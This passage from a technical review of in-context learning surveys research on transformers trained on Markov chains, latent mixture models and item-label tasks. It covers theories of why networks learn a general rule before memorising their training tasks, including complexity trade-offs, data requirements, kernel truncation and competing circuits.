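where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $e^{\kappa}$ the weight on the beginning token. This resembles the interpolation between short and long contexts in the n-gram language models that preceded neural networks. But those models usually fixed the mixing proportions in advance, while here they depend on which matches the sequence happens to contain. The circuit also counts matches with gaps, such as agreement on the older token but not the newer one.

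The method a trained network used depended on the prior. When D'Angelo and colleagues drew the row for each two-token context independently, partial matches carried no information about it. Networks with a beginning token then attended only to that token and to full matches, and came close to the Bayesian optimum. In a hierarchical version, the row for each two-token context was a variation on the row for its most recent token, and the single-token rows were variations on one shared distribution. Partial matches were informative here, and the trained networks spread their attention over them even when a beginning token was available. They also gave more weight to matches on the most recent token, as the hierarchy would suggest. The networks beat every rule that adds a fixed constant to the counts, and a hand-built circuit with two adjustable numbers did as well as they did. The Bayesian predictor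 for this prior has no simple formula, and the best settings for the circuit are still unknown.

*Learning Source Structure* provides a stricter test of shared rows, because its Bayesian predictor can be evaluated numerically. In one of its sources, all 64 rows are distorted copies of one unknown distribution. When a token occurs for the first time, the pair counts for its row are all zero, but the counts in other rows can help estimate it. Eight-layer transformers used this information and came within 0.015 bits of the Bayesian predictor. Copying also appeared only when token order was useful for prediction. When all the rows were identical, order carried no information, and a network trained on ordered text had no advantage over one trained on shuffled text. With moderately distorted rows, the ordered network's advantage was 0.263 bits per token after 64 tokens, compared with 0.262 in the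 Bayesian calculation.

Two layers were not enough for every kind of structure. In another source, each of 16 tokens stood for a pair of states from two independent chains, and the assignment of tokens to pairs changed with every sequence. After 1,024 tokens, two-layer networks were about 0.14 bits per token worse than a predictor given the source's parameters. This gap was close to the 0.12 bits for a Bayesian predictor that treats the tokens as one ordinary chain. Eight-layer networks with more training reduced the gap to 0.040 bits, almost matching the 0.038 bits for the predictor that accounts for the hidden pairing.

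### Chains that do not fit the training prior

A rule based on counting should work for any chain, but a trained network may also have learned assumptions about which chains are likely. Lepage, Mary and Picard (2025), in *Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning*, trained networks on chains with 30 states and sparse rows, so each state usually led to only a few others. With few training chains, the networks memorised them. With many chains, small networks learned neither the chains nor the general method, while large ones developed induction heads and handled new chains. But their error increased when the test chains had fewer states or less sparse rows than those in training.

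Part of the problem was that the network had learned a fixed vector for each state. Lepage and colleagues replaced these vectors with random perpendicular ones, drawn afresh for every sequence, so that the network could only rely on whether two tokens were the same. This made the network slightly worse on chains like those in training but much more robust on others, including chains with more than twice as many states. The network also needed four layers instead of two.

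A network trained on a single transition matrix normally memorises it immediately. But when the states were randomly relabelled in every sequence, the network learned a general method and did about as well on new chains as one trained on a new matrix for every sequence. Thirty states can be relabelled in about $10^{32}$ ways, so the training mixture contained an enormous number of tasks, although they all had the same structure.

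*Learning Source Structure* shows that a network can follow its training prior closely even when that prior is wrong. During training, each token stood for a fixed pair of states from two independent eight-state Markov chains. The paper then tested the networks with the 64 token labels scrambled. The scrambled sequence is still a Markov chain, so a predictor that counts transitions between tokens would eventually learn it. The network kept predicting as if the tokens stood for their original pairs, and after 1,024 tokens it was still 2.31 bits per token worse than a predictor given the true source. A Bayesian predictor with the same mistaken assumption was 2.30 bits worse. In another test, the transition matrices changed after 256 tokens. The network's loss jumped and then recovered slowly, as did the loss of a Bayesian predictor that assumes a fixed source and so keeps counting the old transitions.

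### Stored transitions with sequence-specific parts

In all these experiments except those with a fixed list of chains, the transition probabilities come from the context. A language model also learns many regularities during training, and two groups have built Markov data in which predictions draw on both these regularities and the context.

The closest analogue of latent Dirichlet allocation comes from D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*. All their sequences share one transition matrix $\pi$, but the token it applies to varies. Each sequence has its own weights $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_m$ from a Dirichlet distribution. For every new token, the source picks a lag $g$ with probability $\lambda_g$ and applies the matrix to the token $g$ places back. Given the weights and the earlier tokens, the next token is therefore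 $y_t$ with probability

$$\lambda_1\,\pi(y_{t-1},y_t)+\lambda_2\,\pi(y_{t-2},y_t)+\dots+\lambda_m\,\pi(y_{t-m},y_t) .$$

The weights $\lambda$ correspond to a document's topic proportions, the hidden lag to the topic of a single word, and the shared matrix to the topics' word distributions. The network can store $\pi$ in its parameters, but it has to infer $\lambda$ from each sequence.

D'Angelo and Flammarion constructed a three-layer transformer that does this approximately. For each token, the first layer estimates the probability that each lag produced it, called the lag's responsibility. For example, if the matrix gives the current token a probability of 0.6 after the token one place back and 0.2 after the token two places back, the two lags get responsibilities of 0.75 and 0.25. The second layer averages these responsibilities over the sequence. The third converts the averages into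 attention weights on the last $m$ tokens, and the output layer applies the stored matrix. This computation is one step of mirror descent, an optimisation method suited to weights that must sum to one.

When the context provides little evidence, one step of the method agrees with the Bayesian answer to first order. Trained three-layer networks matched the construction in accuracy and attention patterns, and their first layer contained a close copy of the true transition matrix. In longer sequences, one step falls short of the Bayesian predictor, and five-layer networks did about as well as two steps. More steps are not always better, because running the method to convergence gives the single best-fitting set of weights instead of the Bayesian average. D'Angelo and Flammarion trained with squared error on the last token only, partly to suit the construction, so the match may be less exact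 under ordinary training.

In *Birth of a Transformer* (Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues, 2023), the sequence-specific part is a set of token pairs. One global Markov chain, based on how often each character follows another in Shakespeare, generates most of every sequence. Each sequence also has a few trigger tokens, and each trigger is always followed by the same output token, chosen anew for that sequence. The network has to store the global chain in its weights and infer the pairs from the context. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) gives the example of "Avada", which is often followed by "Kedavra" in texts about Harry Potter.

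After a trigger's first appearance, two-layer transformers predicted its output token correctly more than 99% of the time when all sequences used the same triggers, and 95% of the time when they varied. One-layer transformers managed about 55%. Training went through stages, as in the experiments of Edelman and colleagues. Bietti and colleagues' networks first learned the global pairs, which are stored knowledge, and only later formed an induction head. Edelman and colleagues' networks had no global pairs to learn, so even the rule they learned early had to rely on the context.

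Bietti and colleagues explain the learning by treating weight matrices as memories. If tokens have nearly perpendicular vectors $u_i$ and $v_j$, a matrix of the form $\sum\alpha_{ij}v_ju_i^{\top}$ stores associations between them, so multiplying it by $u_i$ returns the $v_j$ linked to $i$. They tracked these associations in a simplified transformer and found that it learned from the top down, with the output associations first and the attention patterns later.

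The induction head responded only to the trigger tokens when these were the same in every sequence, but to any repeated token when they varied. With varying triggers, the network's prediction could therefore follow either the copied continuation or the global chain. The network often predicted the copied token when that token was unlikely under the global chain, since an unlikely continuation is better evidence of a trigger.

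## Theories of why the general rule is learned before the individual tasks

On a finite list of training tasks, the memorising predictor has the lowest possible training loss. Yet networks in the regression, Markov-chain and classification experiments often learned the generalising predictor first, and with enough tasks some kept it until training ended. Wurgaft and colleagues ask why a network would learn a rule that underfits its training data, and why, of all the rules that underfit, it learns the one that matches the process that generated the tasks.

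Part of the explanation is that when there are many training tasks, the general rule fits almost as well as memorising them. A large random sample of tasks resembles the distribution it came from, so for any given context the memorising predictor's forecast approaches the generalising predictor's as the number of tasks grows. But this doesn't explain why a network learns the general rule first, even though memorising fits better, or why it sometimes abandons the general rule later. Researchers have tried to explain the order by the simplicity of each predictor, the data each one requires, the sequence in which networks learn the parts of a function, and the speed at which circuits form.

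### Loss against complexity

Wurgaft and colleagues treat training as a contest between two hypotheses. The network starts with a preference for the simpler predictor, and the training data gradually shift that preference towards the more accurate one. They model the network's forecast as a mixture of the memorising predictor $M$ and the generalising predictor $G$,

$$h=\sigma(\eta)\,M+\big(1-\sigma(\eta)\big)\,G,\qquad \sigma(\eta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},$$

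where $\eta$ is the log-odds in favour of memorising. After $N$ training steps on $D$ tasks,

$$\eta(N,D)=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L(D)-\log 2\,\big(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta}\big).$$

Here $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorising predictor's training loss is, and $C_M$ and $C_G$ are the complexities of the two predictors in bits. In principle, a predictor's complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Nobody can calculate that length exactly, so Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data each predictor needs with several algorithms and used the smallest result. A program for the memorising predictor has to include all $D$ tasks, so $C_M$ grows with $D$.

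The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that a network's loss falls towards its final value as a power of the training time, in proportion to $1/N^{\alpha}$. For an ordinary Bayesian observer the evidence would grow in proportion to $N$, but under this assumption it grows only as $N^{1-\alpha}$. The second is that networks favour simple solutions, with a prior probability of $2^{-C^{\beta}}$ for a predictor of complexity $C$. Early in training the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. The loss term then grows until it outweighs the complexity term. Setting $\eta=0$ gives the time of the switch:

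$$N^*=\left[\frac{\log 2\,(C_M^{\beta}-C_G^{\beta})}{\gamma\,\Delta L}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

More tasks raise the complexity term in the numerator and lower the loss gap in the denominator, and the exponent magnifies both effects. If $\alpha$ were 0.5, for example, doubling the complexity term and halving the loss gap would make the wait 16 times as long.

Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on urns, linear regression, and a classification task with noisy items and two labels. They fitted only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, using a subset of the checkpoints from 11 training runs, and predicted the networks' outputs at the other checkpoints. They repeated this for 72 combinations of setting, network width, context length and task dimension. On average, the formula explained 97% of the variance in the regression networks' predictions and matched the classification networks' predictions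 92% of the time. For urns, the rank correlation was 0.97. With urns, the time of the switch also grew more than proportionally with the number of tasks, as predicted, although at the last two points the networks moved towards memorising more slowly than the formula implies.

Such a close fit from three numbers is good evidence that the two predictors and a gradual trade-off between them describe these networks well, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. For instance, wider networks memorised more, and the formula fits this with a smaller $\beta$ but doesn't explain why width matters. The power law and the preference for simplicity are also assumptions taken from other research. The fits cover only sequences from the training tasks, so they don't test how well the mixture describes behaviour on unseen tasks.

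*Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reaches a similar trade-off from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. In this theory, a Bayesian learner with $n$ samples prefers ridge regression to the memorising solution by log-odds of approximately

$$(\lambda_{\text{mem}}-\lambda_{\text{ridge}})\log n-(\ell_{\text{ridge}}-\ell_{\text{mem}})\,n,$$

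where $\ell$ is a solution's average loss and $\lambda$ is its local learning coefficient, a kind of effective number of parameters. The coefficient is low if the loss stays low over a large region of nearby weights. The first term grows more slowly than the second, so the more accurate solution always wins in the end. Suppose the coefficients differ by 50 and the losses by 0.01. Ridge regression is then preferable up to about 55,000 samples. If the losses differ by only 0.001, it is preferable up to about 670,000.

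The paper trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on regression in eight dimensions. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended close to the memorising predictor, but those trained on between 16 and 128 tasks approached ridge regression first. Networks trained on 362 or more tasks ended close to ridge regression. To compare the complexity of these solutions, the paper took noisy steps around each network's final weights and measured how much the loss rose. The estimated complexity of the memorising networks increased with the number of tasks, and passed that of the ridge networks at about the number of tasks where networks began to approach ridge regression before memorising.

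The measurements fit the pattern the theory requires, but they are incomplete. The coefficient stopped rising above 32 tasks, perhaps because the networks had only partly memorised the list. Above the threshold, no network memorised the list, so there was no memorising solution to measure. Unlike this theory, the formula of Wurgaft and colleagues gives quantitative predictions, but it relies on a complexity measure that does not account for the network's architecture.

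### How much data each predictor needs

Cagnetta and Christensen count how much data it takes to learn each predictor, so they don't need to assume a preference for simplicity. Their data are $N$ documents of $T$ tokens each. Every document comes from one of $D$ random topics over a vocabulary of $K$ words.

A short calculation gives the cost of learning the topics. Estimating one distribution over $K$ words from $m$ tokens leaves an excess loss of about $(K-1)/(2m)$ nats per token, the same rate at which the add-one rule improves with context. If the learner can tell which training documents share a topic, each topic has about $m=NT/D$ tokens. Substituting this gives

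$$\text{excess loss}\approx\frac{D(K-1)}{2NT}\approx\frac{DK}{2NT} .$$

The full proof considers an ideal Bayesian learner that knows how the data arise but not which topics the experimenter drew, and it does not assume that the learner can sort the documents. This learner's total excess loss on a new document equals the information the document adds about the topics. The topics have $D(K-1)$ free probabilities, and $N$ documents provide about $\tfrac12D(K-1)\log N$ nats of information about them, by a standard result. One more document therefore adds about $D(K-1)/(2N)$ nats, and dividing by its $T$ tokens gives the formula. No learner with the same data can do better on average over random topics. The memorising predictor thus becomes available only when the number of training tokens, $NT$, exceeds the number of parameters, about $DK$, which happens at around $DK/T$ documents.

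The add-one rule is cheaper to learn. Up to normalisation, its forecast is a linear function of the word counts, and a general linear map from $K$ counts to $K$ scores has $K^2$ coefficients. Fitting them costs about $K^2/(2NT)$ nats per token. Let $G$ now stand for the average number of nats per token that the add-one rule gains over giving every word the same probability. The rule is worth learning once its cost is below this gain, which requires

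$$N\gtrsim\frac{K^2}{2TG} .$$

The number of topics does not appear in this expression. The add-one rule therefore comes first if $K^2/(2TG)$ is much smaller than $DK/T$, which simplifies to

$$D\gg\frac{K}{2G} .$$

One of the main examples has 32 words, 512 topics and documents of 128 tokens:

| Quantity | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from the add-one rule | $G$ | 0.23 nats per token |
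| Documents needed to learn the add-one rule | $K^2/(2TG)$ | 17 |
| Documents at which specialisation begins | $DK/T$ | 128 |
| Number of topics to exceed for the add-one rule to come first | $K/(2G)$ | 69 |

Between roughly 17 and 128 documents, a model can learn the general rule but not the individual topics. With 32 topics, specialisation would begin at only eight documents, before the add-one rule was worth learning. The change only begins at 128 documents. The formula for the excess loss gives 0.48 nats there, which is more than a uniform guess would lose, so it is accurate only for larger corpora. At 1,280 documents it gives 0.05 nats.

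Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on corpora of different sizes. In the example above, the losses on seen and unseen topics first fell together towards the loss of the add-one rule. With more documents, the loss on seen topics continued to fall and the loss on unseen topics rose. When they plotted the loss on seen topics against $NT/(DK)$, the curves for 12 combinations of vocabulary size and number of topics fell onto a single curve, and its tail declined at the predicted rate. The curves for the rise in loss on unseen topics also coincided on this scale, and those for the early improvement on unseen topics coincided when they divided the number of training tokens by $K^2/G$. These comparisons used no fitted parameters, so they are a stricter test than the fits of Wurgaft and colleagues.

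The two halves of the theory do not have equal support. The theory proves how much training data the best possible learner needs to specialise. Its figure for the add-one rule applies to a learner that searches among linear maps, and Cagnetta and Christensen do not prove that a transformer behaves like one. Their ideal Bayesian learner would use the add-one rule before seeing any training documents, because its prior over topics already implies that rule. The explanation therefore still relies on some preference for simple functions, although the theory makes that preference specific enough to give a number.

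The experiments measure transience as the number of distinct training documents increases. For each corpus size, Cagnetta and Christensen chose the width, learning rate, batch size and training length that worked best, then used the checkpoint with the lowest loss on new documents about seen topics. The curves therefore show what well-tuned networks learn from each amount of data. In the regression experiments, by contrast, one network receives fresh sequences at every step, so data and training time increase together.

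A comparison with older methods of topic recovery shows that transformers use the data efficiently. Spectral methods estimate topics from the frequencies with which words occur together. For fewer topics than words, they begin with a table of word pairs, and the signal that separates the topics consists of eigenvalues of size about $1/(DK)$. Sampling noise in the table is about $1/\sqrt{NK}$ when it contains $N$ independent pairs. The signal exceeds the noise only when

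$$\frac{1}{DK}>\frac{1}{\sqrt{NK}},\quad\text{or}\quad N>D^2K .$$

Doubling the number of topics therefore quadruples the data a spectral method needs, but only doubles the data that the ideal learner needs and that the transformers needed in the experiments. Only the dependence on $D$ can be compared, because one calculation counts pairs and the other counts whole documents. Still, the comparison suggests that the transformers were not recovering topics from pair frequencies alone.

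### The general rule as an early stage of memorising

All these accounts treat the two predictors as rivals, but Turnbull and Simon (2026) argue in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* that in linear regression the general rule is an unfinished version of the memorising one. They studied kernel regression, which predicts by comparing a new input with the training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Each input is an entire prompt, written as one long vector. The method has no attention heads and can't learn new features, but it also generalised first and memorised later.

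Mathematicians can predict the order in which kernel regression learns the parts of a function. For the kernels in this study, it learns simple polynomials of the input first and more complicated ones as the data increase. Turnbull and Simon therefore split the memorising predictor into polynomial terms. The first useful term depends only on the new input $x$ and answers with the average training task. The next has degree three because it multiplies an example's output, its input and the new input. If the training tasks average to zero and vary equally in all directions, the prediction at this stage is $\hat w^{\top}x$ with

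$$\hat w\approx\frac{d}{n+d+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i x_i ,$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ the dimension. In this set-up each coordinate of an input has variance $1/d$, so the sum is on average $n/d$ times the true weight vector $w$. The estimate therefore averages $\frac{n}{n+d+1}\,w$, which points in the right direction for any task, seen or unseen. With eight dimensions and 16 examples, it has 64% of the correct length. Ridge regression consists mainly of this same term, and the two agree more closely as the prompt gets longer.

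The later terms multiply several examples' outputs together, and their sizes depend on finer statistics of the training tasks. The term of degree three uses the tasks' covariance. The memorising terms of degree five use the third cumulant (skewness), and those of degree seven use the fourth (kurtosis, or how heavy the tails are). A Gaussian distribution has no cumulants beyond the second, so these memorising terms are almost absent from the general rule, whose prior is Gaussian. They are present in the memorising predictor because any finite sample of tasks is slightly non-Gaussian. As the learner adds them, its estimates move away from the true task and towards the nearest training task.

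In this setting, a network learns the right general rule, among all the rules that underfit, because stopping partway towards the memorising predictor produces approximately that rule. Under this theory, task diversity depends on the sample's covariance and higher cumulants. Drawing more tasks helps because it makes the covariance more even and the higher cumulants smaller, but an experimenter can achieve both without adding tasks.

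Turnbull and Simon tested this with only four tasks in three dimensions, chosen to have zero mean and equal variance in every direction, which means the task vectors must point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron. They trained a network with a frozen first layer, which approximates kernel regression, and it solved new tasks almost perfectly from prompts of 96 examples. It showed no sign of memorising after a billion training samples, although the theory predicts that it eventually would.

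They then trained 12-layer transformers on 256 tasks in eight dimensions, changing the tasks' higher cumulants while keeping their number, mean and covariance the same. When the tasks were ordinary Gaussian samples, the networks first generalised and then memorised. When the tasks were symmetric about zero and had 30% of the usual fourth cumulant, memorising began later. When they were symmetric and had a fourth cumulant of zero, the network still generalised at the end of training. The ordinary samples were not symmetric, so they differed from the symmetric sets in skewness as well as kurtosis, but comparing the two symmetric sets isolates the effect of the fourth cumulant.

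This experiment is difficult to explain if complexity is measured by compression. All three lists contain 256 vectors, and a symmetric list should be easier to compress because half the vectors determine the rest. If the network preferred short programs, it should have memorised the symmetric lists earlier, but the opposite happened. A complexity measure that depends on how the network represents functions, such as the local learning coefficient, might still explain the result.

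The truncation theory also clarifies an earlier result about linear attention. *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention* (Lu, Letey and colleagues, 2025) gives exact learning curves for linear attention on Gaussian regression. Cagnetta and Christensen describe the result as a genuine transition with increasing task diversity, but without a later change from the general rule to the specialised one. Turnbull and Simon point out that linear attention can't express the memorising predictor, so it can't show transience. A single layer of linear attention combines the products $y_ix_i$ with the new input, which is essentially the term of degree three. It can learn the general rule because it can't express terms of higher degree.

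So far the derivation covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs, and it relies on approximations to the kernel. In other settings, the general rule may not be part of the memorising rule in this sense. For example, transformers trained on Markov chains used different circuits for pair inference and pair retrieval. Transience can occur in kernel regression without competing circuits, but circuits may still play a role where researchers have found them.

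### A race between circuits

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, developed the theory of competing circuits for a classification task. They generated $D$ random items and gave each a fixed label, $+1$ or $-1$. A training sequence listed $T=100$ labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could predict the missing label by copying it from the matching item in the sequence or by recalling it from training. A one-layer transformer memorised the labels when $D$ was far below about 10,000 and learned to copy when $D$ was far above that.

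They explained this with a model in which an attention head copies, a feed-forward network memorises, and the output adds their contributions. Two numbers describe the head: $\beta$, the strength with which it matches identical items, and $w$, the strength with which it uses the label it finds. Near the start of training, they grow according to

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=\frac{c}{T}\big(e^{\beta}-c_2w\big),\qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt}=\frac{c}{T}\,w\,e^{\beta},$$

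where $c$ is the average probability the feed-forward network gives to the wrong label and $c_2$ is between 0 and 1. At first the feed-forward network is guessing, so $c$ is one half. As it memorises labels, $c$ falls, and the attention head learns more slowly because fewer errors remain to correct. If $c$ reaches zero before the head has formed, copying never develops.

To turn this into a prediction, Nguyen and Reddy compared two times. With unlimited items nothing can be memorised, and copying takes about $\sqrt{2\pi}\,T e^{-\beta_0}$ steps, where $\beta_0$ is the initial matching strength. With $D$ items, the total learning signal available to the head is

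$$I_D=2\int_0^\infty c(t)\,dt,$$

and copying develops only if this exceeds the time it takes with unlimited items. The formula also separates speed from capacity. If the feed-forward network can't store all the labels, $c$ never reaches zero, the integral is infinite, and the head eventually learns to copy however slow it is. If the network can store them, the integral is finite and the outcome depends on which circuit learns faster.

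Nguyen and Reddy then trained feed-forward networks separately on 500 to 50,000 items. The integral grew approximately as $D^{0.7}$ and was finite throughout this range, so capacity was not the limit. Since the time to learn copying is proportional to $T$, the threshold in $D$ should grow as $T^{1/0.7}$, or $T^{1.43}$. They measured an exponent of 1.41 in the full transformer, which means that doubling the context length raises the threshold by a factor of about 2.7. This is strong evidence for the race in this task, because the predicted exponent came from networks with no attention head.

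In the theory, the time needed to learn copying is exponentially sensitive to the initial weights, so near the threshold, networks that differ only in their random initial weights should either learn to copy early or fail. About 250 runs showed this split, with few cases in between. According to the theory, training also starts from a small statistical clue: the target's label is slightly more likely to be the more common label in the context. When every context had exactly 50 labels of each kind, this clue disappeared, and many more networks failed to learn copying.

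The race explains why a network that learns to copy does so before it has memorised the items. If the network later stops copying, the cause is an unusual one, a penalty on large weights. Once the head copies well, the remaining loss is tiny and memorising slows greatly. Without a penalty, $w$ keeps growing and the head keeps copying. If training penalises the head's weights, the penalty gradually outweighs the benefit of copying as the feed-forward network memorises more labels, and $w$ shrinks to zero. In the experiments, copying was transient only when the penalty on the attention head was larger than that on the feed-forward network.

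This differs from regression and topic models because the task's target always has an exact match in the context, so copying can bring the loss as close to zero as memorising can. In regression, the memorising predictor does better on seen tasks, and a network can lose the general rule even with no penalty on its weights. The two kinds of transience may therefore have different causes even though their accuracy curves look alike.

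### Whether the general rule can last

Theorists disagree about what happens when training continues indefinitely on a large but finite list of tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the loss of the general rule is "inevitable" as the corpus grows, unless something limits the learner's parameters or training. Gibson and colleagues propose an upper threshold in the number of Markov chains, beyond which a network uses the general rule indefinitely. Much of the disagreement comes from what each theory assumes about capacity:

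| Source | Assumption about capacity | With unlimited training |
|---|---|---|
| Cagnetta and Christensen | The learner can represent all the topics | It specialises |
| Turnbull and Simon | Kernel regression can keep adding terms | It memorises |
| Wurgaft and colleagues | Larger networks have a weaker preference for simplicity, with no fixed limit on storage | It memorises, but the wait can become extremely long |
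| Nguyen and Reddy | The network can store every label in the range tested | Copying lasts unless a weight penalty removes it |
| Gibson and colleagues | The network can't reliably store and retrieve too many chains | The general rule lasts above the upper threshold |

The first and last rows are compatible because Cagnetta and Christensen selected the best width for each condition, while Gibson and colleagues kept the network the same size as they added chains. In Cagnetta and Christensen's experiments, wider networks were better when there were more topics. At Gibson and colleagues' estimated threshold of about 7,000 chains, the ten-state chains have 630,000 free transition probabilities, which is a lot to store in a two-layer network with 64-dimensional token vectors. With enough tasks, any network of fixed size must fail to store them accurately enough to beat the general rule.

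Limited storage is a less convincing explanation for the regression threshold in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. A set of 362 tasks is above that threshold but consists of fewer than 3,000 numbers, and the network has 2.65 million parameters. Computing the memorising predictor from those numbers may require much more capacity than storing them, and smaller networks did have slightly lower thresholds. But the paper's theory predicts that every network will eventually memorise, and the paper does not establish why some did not.

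The networks may have had too little training to switch to memorising, although those near the threshold reached their best performance on unseen tasks well before training ended. Alternatively, networks may become harder to change during training. The complexity estimates for all the networks fell at about the time the near-threshold networks reached that peak. Earlier work on a similar transformer linked such a fall to many weights collapsing towards zero, which might prevent a later switch to memorising.

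The formula of Wurgaft and colleagues makes it hard to settle by experiment whether networks trained on many tasks eventually memorise them. For any finite list of tasks, the loss gap is positive, so the predicted wait before memorisation is finite, but it grows without limit as the gap approaches zero. In their urn experiments, networks trained on many tasks still drifted slowly towards the memorising predictor. They present this as evidence against the claim of Raventós and colleagues that, above the threshold, more training only brings a network closer to the general rule. The evidence is indirect because that claim concerned regression.

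If capacity sets the limit, larger networks should memorise longer lists, but in Raventós and colleagues' experiments a larger network did not always have a higher threshold.

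## Training experiments that vary how the mixture is made up

Most of the experiments so far gave every training task the same frequency and the same form, such as linear regression or a Markov chain. Other researchers have made some items much more common than others, combined several kinds of function, trained and tested on differently shaped distributions of tasks, and drawn a new distribution for every sequence.

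Papers on this subject use "diversity" in three senses, and a result about one may not hold for the others. The first is the number of tasks, which Raventós and colleagues varied to find their threshold in regression. The second is the number of function classes, where all linear functions, for example, count as one class. The third is the spread of the tasks, or how much of the task space they cover, which Goddard and colleagues varied with their spherical caps. A million weight vectors pointing in almost the same direction are many tasks, but they belong to one class and have very little spread.

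### Bursts, rare classes and changing labels

The image task in which Singh and colleagues found transience comes from *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022). Chan and colleagues asked why language models learn from context without being trained specifically to do so, and suspected that the cause lay in features of natural data. For example, words come in bursts, so a rare name that appears once on a page is likely to appear there again.

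In Singh and colleagues' sequences, the character to be classified was always repeated among the eight labelled images. Chan and colleagues called such sequences "bursty" and varied the share of training data they made up. The remaining sequences used random images, so the context rarely contained the answer and the network had to recall the label from training, which Chan and colleagues call in-weights learning. They tested in-context learning on characters absent from training.

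A higher proportion of bursty sequences improved in-context learning and reduced in-weights learning, and so did a larger number of characters. Of the three senses of diversity, the number of characters is the closest to the number of tasks. With 90% of sequences bursty, Chan and colleagues increased the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the images. In-context learning improved each time, but it needed both bursts and many characters. More varied images of each character had the same effect, apparently because the variation made the labels harder to store.

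In another experiment, each character had several possible labels, one of which applied throughout any given sequence. This also favoured in-context learning. Of the changes, this one is closest to adding a latent task, because the label can't be determined from the weights alone. If a character has ten equally likely labels, a network that ignores the context will be right only a tenth of the time.

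In these experiments, networks that became good at learning from context were poor at memorising labels, and vice versa. The two abilities coexisted when character frequencies followed a power law, with the character of rank $r$ appearing in proportion to $1/r^{\alpha}$. With 12,800 characters and $\alpha=1$, the ten most common make up about 29% of the images, compared with less than 0.1% when all are equally common. Networks trained on this mixture memorised the labels of the ten common characters and also learned new characters from context. With equal frequencies they learned only from context, and with steeper power laws they lost that ability. They did not memorise the labels of rare characters at any $\alpha$. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

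A network's size also affects how rare a task can be before the network fails to store it. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) added number-comparison and modular-addition tasks at controlled frequencies to the pretraining data of OLMo, an open language model. Wider models learned the tasks at frequencies too low for narrower models to learn them.

Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never did better than chance at learning new characters from context, although LSTMs had outperformed transformers on GINC. A likely reason is that GINC only required a network to recognise one of five familiar tasks, whereas learning a new character requires retrieving a label from a particular earlier position, which attention makes easy.

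Later work has refined the idea of burstiness. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) separates how often a pair of tokens recurs from how reliably the second token follows the first. Bursty image sequences increase both, so Chan and colleagues' results don't show which matters more. *Contrast Matters* (2026) studies real language tasks, where examples vary in their similarity to the target. It finds that contrast between the examples in a context also matters, and that this separates in-context learning from indiscriminate copying of labels. Similarly, the distractor in the image task prevents the network from simply choosing the most common label.

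### The nested steps behind an induction head

*The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning* (Reddy, 2024) reproduced these effects with random vectors in place of images and a much smaller network, which had two attention layers with one head each, followed by a small classifier. More classes, more repetition within a sequence and more variation within each class again favoured in-context learning. Class frequencies that followed a power law with exponent 1 again allowed both in-context learning and learning in the weights.

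Reddy attributes the power-law result to a race between memorization and in-context learning, like the one Nguyen and Reddy later analysed. Common classes appear often enough for the network to store them, while the many rare classes keep the loss high enough for an in-context method to develop.

When some sequences lacked the answer in their context, Reddy's network always ended up relying on its weights, because an in-context method can't solve those sequences. In the earlier experiments, Chan and colleagues' networks still used the context when 10% of sequences lacked the answer. Their measurements for the power-law experiments ended at 500,000 steps, and Singh and colleagues later found that in-context learning can decline long after that, so longer training might have removed the difference.

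To study how in-context learning begins, Reddy added sequences with new classes and random labels. Accuracy rose slowly at first, then jumped when an induction head formed. Each context contained eight of the 32 possible labels. During the slow phase, the network learned to guess among those eight, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8.

A simplified model explains why the jump is abrupt. Let $\delta$ be how strongly each label attends to the item before it, $\beta$ how strongly the final item attends to labels whose stored item matches it, and $\xi$ how strongly the classifier uses the labels it receives. With $N$ labelled items in the context and $L$ possible labels,

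$$s=\frac{e^{\delta}}{e^{\delta}+N},\qquad a=\frac{e^{\beta s}}{e^{\beta s}+2N},\qquad b=\frac{1}{e^{\beta s}+2N},$$

$$\text{loss}=\log\!\Big(1+(N-1)e^{-\xi(a-b)}+(L-N)e^{-\xi a}\Big).$$

Here $s$ is the share of a label's attention that goes to its own item, $a$ is the final item's attention to the correct label, and $b$ is the final item's attention to each of the other tokens. The steps are nested because $s$ affects the loss only through $a$ and $b$, which matter only if $\xi$ is above zero.

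All three strengths start at zero, so changing $\delta$ or $\beta$ alone has no effect. Increasing $\xi$ lowers the loss because it rules out the $L-N$ labels absent from the context. With $N=8$ and $L=32$, the loss can fall from $\log 32\approx3.5$ to $\log 8\approx2.1$. Once $\xi$ has grown, $\beta$ and $\delta$ become useful and amplify each other. With $\beta=5$, the correct label receives about 10% of the attention if $\delta=0$, but 90% if $\delta$ is large.

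The model also predicts that training should become unreliable if every possible label appears in every context, because guessing among the context's labels then gives no advantage. Reddy tested this by setting $L=N=8$ in a small version of the network. Only two of six training runs learned the in-context method, and the other four slowly settled at a worse solution. This is good evidence that the early guessing stage helps the induction head form, although six runs are a small sample.

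*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* studies a similar item-label task and proves that the three corresponding parameters emerge in a fixed order. In its simplified transformer, the time they take to emerge grows with the square of the context length.

### Choosing between function classes

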